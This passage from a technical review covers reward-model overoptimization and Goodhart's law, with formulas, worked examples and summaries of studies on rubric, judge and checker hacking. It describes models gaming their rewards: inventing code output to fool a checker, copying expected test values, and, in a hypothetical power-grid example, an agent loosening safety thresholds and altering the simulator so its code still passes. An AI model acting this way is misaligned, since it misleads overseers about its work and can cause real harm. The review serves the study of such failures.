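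In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of single conversations give too little weight to regret, entrenched beliefs and growing reliance on a chatbot. They cite families who described weeks of increasing reliance, lost sleep and social withdrawal before a crisis. These accounts make slow harms plausible but don't establish how common they are, or how much of the harm the chatbot caused.

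A developer can measure slow harms by keeping a randomly chosen group of users on the old version for several months and surveying both groups. The survey should include people who stopped using the product, since harm may be the reason they left. The developer should measure the gain over the same months as the harm, because some of the gain may disappear once the novelty wears off.

### Choosing the checkpoint with the best score

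Developers usually measure many checkpoints and keep the one with the highest score. That score is likely to be too high, because luck helps determine which checkpoint comes first. Suppose 16 checkpoints all have a true gain of 2.0 points, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.8. The largest of the 16 errors averages 1.77 standard errors, so the best measured gain will average about 3.4. If harm is 1.0 point, the estimated exchange rate will be about 0.29 instead of 0.5. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest measured exchange rate adds a second bias, because it also favours checkpoints whose harm the developer has underestimated. Checkpoints from the same run tend to share some of their errors, which makes the bias smaller than in this example.

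In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured how much selection inflated scores when language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better. They compared the final scores with accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. When the models chose between versions using the same 16 questions each time, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points too high. Testing both the starting and the current instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. A developer should therefore choose a checkpoint on one set of prompts and estimate its gain and harm on another set large enough to give a useful interval.

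### What a study should report

At a minimum, a study should report the metric and the harm for both the starting model and the chosen one, with sample sizes and standard errors. If it reports a ratio, it should include a Fieller interval, even if the interval is unbounded. It should give the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate for each model, the number of human labels used to estimate them, and whether the harm figures were corrected for detector errors. For severe harms with no observed events, it should give the highest rate consistent with the data. Readers also need to know how long the test lasted, how many checkpoints the developer compared, and whether the final measurements came from fresh prompts.

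## How reward-model scores come apart from quality

Marginal rates are hard to estimate when gains are small and noisy. Gao and colleagues avoided much of the noise because they used a model as their gold judge and could score as many answers as they liked. Their curves show how quality loss accumulates as optimization continues, and much of the later work on the subject builds on them.

This 6-billion-parameter judge came from an earlier OpenAI project, InstructGPT, and always labelled the higher-scoring answer as better. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and were trained on 90,000 of the judge's 100,000 labelled pairs. The language model had 1.2 billion parameters, and best-of-n sampling used up to 60,000 samples. Human labels are less consistent than this judge's, so a proxy trained on the same number of human comparisons would probably be worse.

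One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 samples, the answer a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100 samples, the top answer was a muddled one about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, and the gold score fell to −0.34. Out of 30,000 samples, the top answer was about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Scores for single questions fluctuate like this, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

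### The curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted average gold reward R against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. One formula fitted each method:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and between proxies. A larger a makes gold reward rise faster, and a larger b makes its curve bend down sooner. The curve bends partly because the proxy becomes less reliable on answers unlike its training examples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. The formula still predicted gold reward well when they tried 60,000 samples, or 10 nats.

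Gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at

d* = a / (2b)

and the gold reward there is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b − b × log d, so the peak is at

d* = exp(a/b − 1)

and the gold reward there is b × d*.

With invented values of a = 0.8 and b = 0.15 for best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = 2.67, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 7.1 nats, or about 3,300 samples. Its value there is 1.07 standard deviations of the gold judge's scores.

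The peak for reinforcement learning depends exponentially on a/b, so a small error in the fitted constants shifts the peak a lot. With a = 0.8, the peak is at 28 nats if b = 0.3 and at 81 nats if b = 0.25. Gao and colleagues also warn that this formula probably fails near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

### Shortfall per unit of proxy gain

These formulas describe only the gold reward, and an exchange rate needs the proxy score as well. Suppose the proxy score rises in a straight line, P = a × d, so that it starts with the same slope as the gold reward. For best-of-n the shortfall is then

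P − R = a × d − (a × d − b × d²) = b × d²

The average and marginal shortfall per unit of proxy gain, worked out like the exchange rates for harm, are then

average = b × d / a = d / (2d*)

marginal = 2b × d / a = d / d*

The marginal shortfall is always twice the average. With the invented constants, the figures are as follows.

| Samples | KL (nats) | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Average shortfall | Marginal shortfall |
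|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.52 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.94 | 1.06 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| 3,300 | 7.1 | 2.13 | 1.07 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 2.53 | 1.03 | 0.59 | 1.19 |

At its peak, the gold reward has risen by half as much as the proxy score, and the next increment of proxy gain adds nothing to it. Beyond the peak, each further unit of proxy gain adds more than a unit of shortfall, so the gold reward falls. The curve is very flat near the top. Generating 100 samples achieves 92% of the highest gold reward, and reaching the maximum takes 33 times as many.

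For reinforcement learning, the same steps give an average shortfall of (b/a) × log d and a marginal shortfall of (b/a) × (1 + log d), which is always larger by b/a. Both are negative for very small d, which is another sign that the formula fails there.

The straight line is only an approximation. Gao and colleagues found that it did not fit best-of-n well, because the proxy scores curve slightly downwards. The proxy may also rise faster than the gold reward from the outset. If its slope is c instead of a, the marginal shortfall becomes 1 − (a/c)(1 − d/d*). With c = 1.0 and the same a and b, a fifth of the proxy's gain has no matching gain in gold reward, even at the start. Whatever the shape of the proxy curve, the marginal shortfall equals 1 at the gold reward's peak, because the gold reward has stopped rising there and the proxy score hasn't.

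### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were less prone to overoptimization. For best-of-n, both a and b changed smoothly with reward-model size, and b fell as size increased. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a fit every size, so only b changed. These trends were regular enough for Gao and colleagues to predict the peak gold reward achievable with a reward model of a given size.

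More data also helped. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and larger reward models needed nearly as many to do better. Training on four times as many different comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while making four passes over the same comparisons made no difference.

Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the only two sizes they tried. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

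In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the widely used KL penalty raised the proxy score that the model reached at a given KL divergence, but not the gold reward, so it widened the gap between the two. Its effect on gold reward was the same as that of stopping early. They caution that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

A KL limit also doesn't carry over from one method to another. Best-of-n picks among answers that the starting model already gives, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last and moves further from the starting model. With the invented constants, a limit of 10 nats would be past the peak for best-of-n but little more than a third of the way to it for reinforcement learning. A cap on the proxy score, such as the one Meta has placed on reward-model win rates, should carry over better because the relation between proxy and gold scores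 was similar for the two methods.

A small KL divergence is no guarantee of safety either. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45 of training. Its accuracy on 84 test examples fell from 50% to 33%, and the logged KL was still below 0.01. (Some training logs average KL over the words of an answer and others add it up, so this figure may not be comparable with Gao's.)

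Developers can also collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model partway through. If a and b stayed the same in every round and the distances added up to d, splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds would add b × d × log k to the gold reward, because each round would in effect start a new curve. Gao and colleagues expect this formula to fail when the rounds become very short, but they left testing it to others.

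### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the comparisons, making preferred answers more likely and rejected answers less likely, relative to the starting model. Because there is no separate reward model to exploit, one might hope that DPO would avoid overoptimization.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4, the gold judge, compared each summary with one from the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Models with a loose constraint performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest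 model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

Gao's reinforcement learning formula fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fit about as well as Gao's reinforcement learning formula, so the results don't favour either of Gao's formulas. Model size mattered more here than in Gao's experiment, probably because a model trained with DPO is in effect its own reward model, so enlarging the policy also enlarges the reward model.

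Methods such as DPO have no separate proxy score to watch. The closest thing is an implicit reward, based on how much more likely the trained model is than the starting model to give an answer. Among models of the same size, this reward's accuracy at picking the preferred summary had no visible relation to the win rate. A developer using DPO therefore needs an outside judge to find where the win rate peaks.

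### How much optimization a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, meaning the largest divergence from the starting model that the developer allows. They prove that, if the gold rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution, the average gain cannot exceed

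σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of those rewards, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

The formula combines two limits. The best of N answers scores about σ√(2 log N) above the average, and picking it uses roughly log N nats, so a budget of K nats can raise the score by at most σ√(2K) above the average. The other limit comes from the comparisons, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and give no information about any others. A system can do no better than pick the best of the answers that suit the prompt, however large its budget.

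Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that nearly reach this upper bound, with √M instead of M inside the logarithm. For large M, the two bounds differ by a factor of about 1.4, so the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either log M or K, whichever is smaller.

Aouad and colleagues advise letting the budget K grow in step with log(pM). A smaller budget gives up gains that the data could support, while a larger one allows more exploitation of the proxy's errors without raising the limit on achievable gains. Each tenfold increase in comparisons justifies about 2.3 more nats. Since best-of-n uses about log n − 1 nats, ten times as many comparisons support about ten times as many samples. Aouad and colleagues do not estimate p for any real dataset, so their advice covers how fast the budget should grow but not where it should start.

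Returns to data diminish quickly under this formula. If every answer suited every prompt, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise the ceiling by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold judge and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, sampled 600 answers to each from a small language model, and arranged the answers in 300 pairs per prompt. They trained the proxies on between 600 and all 300,000 of the resulting comparisons. They then used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold reward that its picks reached at any number of samples.

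For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, too close to the √(log M) result to tell which fits better. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fit better than log M. When Aouad and colleagues added noise to the gold judge's labels, changing about a third of them, the share of variation explained by the fits fell to around 95% or 96%.

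The evidence for the budget advice is weaker than these figures suggest. The regressions fit the height of the peak but not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so the advice about K rests mainly on the theory. The theory assumes that gold rewards are normally distributed, but they were visibly skewed for the four prompts the paper examines. Aouad and colleagues also used no human labels and trained no language model. They imitated reinforcement learning by giving more weight to sampled answers with high proxy scores, which produced almost the same fits as best-of-n.

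### Rubrics

Many developers now use rubrics for open-ended tasks. A rubric lists criteria for answers to a particular prompt, and a language model checks each answer against them one by one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The two scores rose together at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Constant leniency in the training judge cannot alone explain why one score fell while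 the other rose, because it would inflate that judge's scores throughout.

The score on the training rubrics was almost useless as a warning. Yang and colleagues repeated the science run but randomly left out about half of the criteria at each step, so that the model could not rely on any one of them. The stronger judge's late score rose from 50.4% in the original run to 57.4% in the repeat, while the score on the full training rubrics was about 95% in both.

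Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, came close to measuring a marginal shortfall directly. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a more accurate training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

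These shares leave out criteria that the model stopped meeting, and requiring unanimity makes them low estimates. Even so, they don't look like the simple d/d* line. They start well above zero, which suggests that the proxy rose faster than quality from the start, and with the better judge they don't visibly rise. The marginal shortfall can apparently stay flat for a whole training run if the judge is good enough.

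*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the largest loss of quality per unit of gain. After rubric training, Qwen3-4B's score on a medical benchmark's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on broader criteria, written by doctors and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0, a loss of about 5 points per point gained. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which required it not to bury the referral in a long text. A stronger KL penalty restored the doctors' score only once the model stopped learning, much as Gao's results would suggest.

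The rate also depended on how the reward combined the criteria. A version that gave credit only when an answer met a whole group of related criteria raised the first score to 35.0 and lowered the second to 36.8. The second score fell about 2 points for each point the first gained.

### Model judges

A language model can also act as the judge without a rubric. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, using judges that compared two stories and picked the better one. The gold judge had 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit votes. Some training judges gave a verdict immediately, and others reasoned first.

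The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the non-reasoning judges did on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, the models trained with reasoning judges reached a lower peak Elo rating from the gold judge. They then lost an average of 130 Elo points from peak to end, compared with 60 for models trained with non-reasoning judges. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer the peak version to the final one in about 68% of comparisons for the first group and 59% for the second. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. Either way, a judge's accuracy before optimization was a poor guide to how the gold judge would rate the models trained with it.

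Two other results complicate Gao's findings. Under the reasoning judges, a writer model with 8 billion parameters peaked near step 130, and one with 4 billion peaked near step 320. Gao found that size had little effect, but measured optimization by KL divergence rather than steps, and a larger model may reach the same divergence in fewer steps. The weakest of five constraints on drift also gave the highest gold score, so a KL budget can be too tight as well as too loose.

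Answers to school mathematics problems can be checked for correctness without relying on another model. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) rewarded small language models when a judge model, which wasn't shown the correct answers, accepted their solutions. When a 3-billion-parameter judge scored a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The gap between acceptance and accuracy therefore grew by 42 percentage points. With one of the weakest judges, which had 1 billion parameters, accuracy fell to 2%.

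Average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points in any of the 12 pairings of model and judge, so there was no clear early period in which the proxy helped. The smaller model's lack of clear improvement may not be due to the judge, because rewarding correct answers directly didn't detectably help it either. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did gain 5 points from that reward. In one accepted solution, every step was right except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

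### Automatic tests

Programs that check answers also make mistakes, and the kind of mistake matters more than the number. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) added errors to an exact checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker made a moderate number of random errors, models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate as with the exact checker. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off too low. When the word was "python", accuracy collapsed to nearly zero, because the models learned to write code and invent its output. The share of wrong answers that the checker accepted at the start did not predict the outcome.

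*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, also concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. It describes a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% once a stronger model wrote them.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) presents a more hopeful view of weak test suites for code, citing a theory in which wrong solutions die out as long as the tests pass correct programs more often than wrong ones. However, the theory assumes that errors are random, and Egashira's "python" example shows what can happen when they are not. The test-suite study also found that programs written during training exposed faults in the tests for 74 tasks that an earlier audit had marked as clean.

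An exchange rate can use cheating on tests as its numerator. *Countdown-Code* (2026) shows a model some tests and hides others, then counts the solutions that cheat, for example by copying expected values from the visible tests. It divides this count by the number of solutions that pass the visible tests, because dividing by all solutions would give a perfect record to a model that passed no tests. The result is the amount of cheating per unit of proxy success, which is close to an average exchange rate.

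### Lost quality and harm

Outside mathematics and code, most of these curves show quality as scored by a model, and those scores can also miss flaws. In one of Raychev's settings, 94% of the model's stories began with the same line when its judged quality peaked. When a different, much larger model compared the best stories from the two kinds of training, its choices matched the gold judge's ranking in only 42 of 80 cases, too few to confirm that ranking.

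Whether a panel judges with the rubric can reverse which model it prefers. In Mahmoud's medical run with the more accurate training judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

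None of these curves measures harm. A drop in factual correctness could come from wrong drug doses or wrong dates, and much of the fall in gold reward may come from rambling that hurts nobody. Harm can also grow while gold reward is still rising, as El and Zou's results on sales pitches suggest, so the peak of a gold curve is not a safe place to stop optimizing. Finding a safer stopping point would require scoring the same checkpoints for a particular harm, such as advice that delays emergency care, and plotting that harm against the same proxy score.

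## Why the exchange rate worsens, and when it does not

In Gao's experiments, each further unit of proxy score reduced quality by more than the one before, while in Mahmoud's runs with the more accurate judge, each unit reduced it by roughly the same amount. The pattern depends on why the proxy departs from the target. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four possible reasons, corresponding to regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants of Goodhart's law. Gao and colleagues used this taxonomy to interpret the reward-model curves.

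### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In the regressional variant, the proxy is the target plus random noise. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the noise happened to favour it, and selecting for high scores selects for both. Let X be the gold reward and Z the noise, so that the proxy score is X + Z. If X and Z are independent and follow normal distributions, then on average

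gold gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance. With equal variances, a proxy gain of 2 brings a gold gain of 1. Half of every proxy gain is illusory however far optimization goes, so the average and marginal shortfalls both stay at 0.5. Even if the noise had nine times the variance of the gold reward, a tenth of each proxy gain would be real.

Noise of this kind therefore cannot make quality fall. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, so they conclude that the noise had some other distribution or that another variant was involved. They use noise to explain only the difference between the initial slopes of the proxy and gold curves. In the earlier example with slopes of 1.0 and 0.8, the noise would have a quarter of the gold reward's variance.

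The rate of harm can rise even when the shortfall is constant. Suppose exaggeration across posts is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and posts above 2.33, initially 1% of the total, contain a false claim. If each unit of proxy gain raises average exaggeration by 0.5, the share of false posts rises to 3.4%, then 9.2%, then 20.3%. The marginal rate increases from 2.4 percentage points per unit to about 11, although average exaggeration grows steadily.

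In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds among ordinary outputs no longer holds at extreme scores. Longer medical answers may be better up to a few hundred words, but not at the 10,000 characters that one rubric-trained model wrote about a baby's fever. The exchange rate looks good early in optimization and worsens later.

The causal variant arises when the proxy and the target are correlated but raising the proxy does not raise the target. For example, well-researched answers tend to have more citations, but a model that learns to add citations does not do more research as a result. All of the proxy gain is then shortfall, starting with the first optimization step. If the model invents the citations, harm also grows from the first step.

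In the adversarial variant, other people learn what the metric rewards and exploit it. YouTube's click-through metric became a worse guide as uploaders turned to misleading thumbnails. The exchange rate can worsen like this even if the platform doesn't change its ranking formula, and a test that ends before uploaders respond will miss it.

### What the objective leaves out

Extremal failures are easiest to understand when the things people value compete for limited resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a recommender system with four valuable attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is their sum. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. The company optimizes only ad revenue and engagement quality.

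Suppose these two start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and the first two rise together while the other two fall together. In the figures below, the rates are the diversity and well-being lost per unit of proxy gain.

| Proxy score | Diversity and well-being | Total value | Average rate | Marginal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.0 | 16.0 | – | 0.14 |
| 6 | 12.8 | 18.8 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
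| 10 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 19.5 | 0.65 | 1.60 |
| 14 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 1.00 | 7.00 |

The early trades are worthwhile because they give up a little of what is plentiful for a lot of what is scarce. Past a proxy score of 10, the trades reduce total value because what they give up has become scarce. The proxy can still rise to 14.1, where diversity and well-being reach zero and total value is lower than at the start.

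Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that leaving any attribute out of the objective can cause arbitrarily large losses under certain conditions. Eventually, no attribute can rise without another falling. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, which tends to happen when further gains in an attribute matter less or require larger sacrifices in others. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. The objective must also stay fixed while the system optimizes it fully. In the recommender example, the loss is limited because pushing diversity below zero would not free any more attention for ads.

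The result fails if the system can hold the omitted attributes constant, since every proxy gain is then a real gain. It also fails if people update the objective or stop the system in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a small enough step is sure to help if the system wastes nothing and the proxy covers the attributes that matter most at that point. In the example, total value is highest when all four attributes reach 5, so the company should stop there.

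At first, there may also be no conflict between raising the metric and avoiding harm. A clumsy post can become both livelier and more accurate, which may be why disinformation fell when El and Zou trained Llama to write social media posts.

### Rare answers with enormous scores

The regression formula assumes normal noise, which makes very large errors extremely unlikely. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso consider heavy-tailed errors, whose probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as their size grows. They prove that a model can then reach any average proxy score while its true quality barely changes and its KL divergence from the starting model stays arbitrarily close to zero, so a KL penalty gives no protection against this.

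A model can raise its average proxy score by occasionally giving an answer that the proxy greatly overrates. Suppose that before optimization, the chance of an error above t is 1/t². If 1% of the optimized model's answers have errors above 1,000, its average proxy score rises by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. If one answer in 100,000 has an error above a million, the score still rises by at least 10 points, but the divergence is only 0.00015 nats. If the chance of an error above t were e^−t instead, either change would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

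Nearly all of this proxy gain is shortfall, but the harm per unit of gain could still be very low. Even if every overrated answer were dangerous, the second model would give only one dangerous answer in 100,000 for a gain of 10 points.

If the error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the optimal model's quality rises without limit as the developer relaxes the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption probably fails in practice, and they found that weakening it in some natural ways makes the result false. The heavy-tailed result is also limited, because it proves that bad models with high scores exist but not that training will find them.

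Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models to see which case applies. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from a Llama chatbot. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. A model that gave the highest-scoring string in 1% of its answers would gain less than 0.03 points of reward for about 13 nats of KL divergence. Both findings suggest light tails, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

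Metrics such as sales or views may be riskier, since a few items often account for much of the total. Capping the reward for each answer prevents this failure, but capping only the average does not, because a few enormous scores can still bring the average up to the cap.

### A rare output that wins in the end

An error needn't be enormous to cause harm if optimization goes far enough. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, here labelled A, B and C.

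| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy gives 60% of its weight to true quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature that C has a lot of. It looks like a good proxy at the start, when its correlation with quality is 0.88, because A scores higher than B on both measures and C is rare.

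The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each output's probability by e^(k × proxy score), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 100%. The number k grows as the developer weakens the penalty. Applying this formula to the example gives these results.

| k | KL (nats) | Proxy score | True quality | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 3.8% |
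| 30 | 0.6 | 0.619 | 0.862 | 6.8% |
| 60 | 0.7 | 0.622 | 0.840 | 11.9% |
| 120 | 1.1 | 0.626 | 0.745 | 31.0% |
| 240 | 2.9 | 0.637 | 0.484 | 83.2% |

At first, optimization mostly replaces B with A, and quality improves. Once B has nearly gone, the proxy score can rise further only if C replaces A. Each such replacement raises the proxy score by 0.02 points and lowers quality by 0.5 points, a marginal loss of 25 points of quality per point of proxy score. By then, the proxy score has risen by about three-quarters of its possible gain.

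If C is also the harmful output, its share gives an earlier warning than average quality, because it more than triples while quality is still improving. Up to k = 30, the share rises by 0.7 percentage points for each 0.01 points of proxy score, and by the end the rate is 50 percentage points. However, a developer has to know to count C, and one who read 100 outputs from the starting model would have a 13% chance of never seeing it.

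### Errors that do no damage, or help

An error that is the same for every output leaves their ranking unchanged. The harm from other errors depends largely on which outputs they affect. Wahi compares two proxies for the same five outputs. The first overrates two rare, low-quality outputs. Best-of-n selection by this proxy raises the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10 as n grows. The second proxy overrates a worthless output that the system already produces half the time, so selection lowers the average true reward from the start.

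*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some proxy errors even speed up improvement. In its simplified model of reinforcement learning, each output gets a push equal to its current probability times how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The mediocre answer then gets a push about 89 times as strong as the best one. The model settles on the mediocre answer and then learns very slowly. A proxy that wrongly scored this answer at −1 would steer the model towards the best answer instead.

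Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough. The proof assumes a single prompt and exact gradients, but they saw a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier, the model could learn only that one if it got half credit for each, but could learn both if it got credit only for following both. In some other cases, half credit worked better.

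They also prove that errors on sufficiently improbable outputs barely affect training. This is compatible with Gans's calculation, which describes where optimization ends up, because their guarantee covers only a limited training time. The longer the training, the rarer the outputs must be for the guarantee to hold. A rare error can therefore be harmless for most of a run and dominate later.

This makes it hard to judge a proxy in advance. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared the gain in gold reward with the reward model's accuracy at ranking answers. Versions of accuracy that ignored apparently harmless errors usually predicted the gain better, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

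### Quality can turn more than once

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways quality can change as best-of-n and similar methods apply more optimization pressure: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then recover. Quality can recover if moderately high scores are misleading but the very highest scores go to good answers.

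Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that quality changes direction at most once as optimization increases, which would make the best number of samples easy to find. They state it for any bounded, non-negative measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose the bottom half of answers by proxy score are bad, the next 40% are good, the next 9% are bad and the top 1% are good. A single sample is good 41% of the time. The highest-scoring of 3 samples is good 63% of the time, the highest-scoring of 25 is good 29% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 500 is good about 99% of the time, so quality changes direction twice. For best-of-n, the theorem holds if average quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Without evidence of that, a developer who has seen quality change direction once cannot rule out another change.

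### Poor proxies and capable systems

The most pessimistic argument is about consequentialist objectives, which reward outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a fixed objective of this kind tends to lead a sufficiently capable system to catastrophe. In their example, a coding agent manages a power grid and is rewarded for avoiding outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages become less frequent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The measured harm per outage avoided could stay at zero until the blackout.

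Their main theorem gives the least information about people's values that an objective must contain to be safe:

information ≥ D / p

Here p is the best chance a capable system has of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. D is larger when optimizing an arbitrary objective would usually turn out much worse than the safety threshold. If the best outcome scores 1, the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective scores 0.01, then D is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so people would need to make at least 2.3 billion comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger, because describing a single outcome in full might take terabytes.

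The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. But reward models are useful because they generalize between similar cases. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value, and argue that the requirement stays large if outcomes in the same group are nearly always attainable or unattainable together. However, a capable system could probably achieve a broad outcome such as "the power stays on and nobody is hurt" in most environments. If p is close to 1 for such a group, the minimum falls to 2.3 bits. The argument for catastrophe therefore depends on how finely human values distinguish between outcomes, which the theorem takes as given. It also assumes a system that knows its environment and maximizes perfectly, and people who never revise the objective.

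Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a tiny amount of information about people's values is enough for some proxy, at some level of optimization pressure, to do better than acting without information. In Gans's example, a flawed proxy is useful when optimization is limited. At k = 30, quality has risen from 0.743 to 0.862. But the law guarantees only that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist. Wahi's second proxy made things worse from the start, so limiting optimization would reduce the damage without producing a benefit.

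### When early measurements predict later ones

Extrapolation works best when the proxy, the method and the source of the gains all stay the same, as they did when Gao's best-of-n formula predicted gold reward at 60,000 samples. It works badly when one source of gains runs out and further gains come from another. In Gans's example, quality rises by 0.019 for each 0.01-point gain in proxy score up to k = 10, and by 0.015 between k = 10 and k = 30. Extending that trend would predict slower improvement, but quality then falls by 0.25 for each further 0.01.

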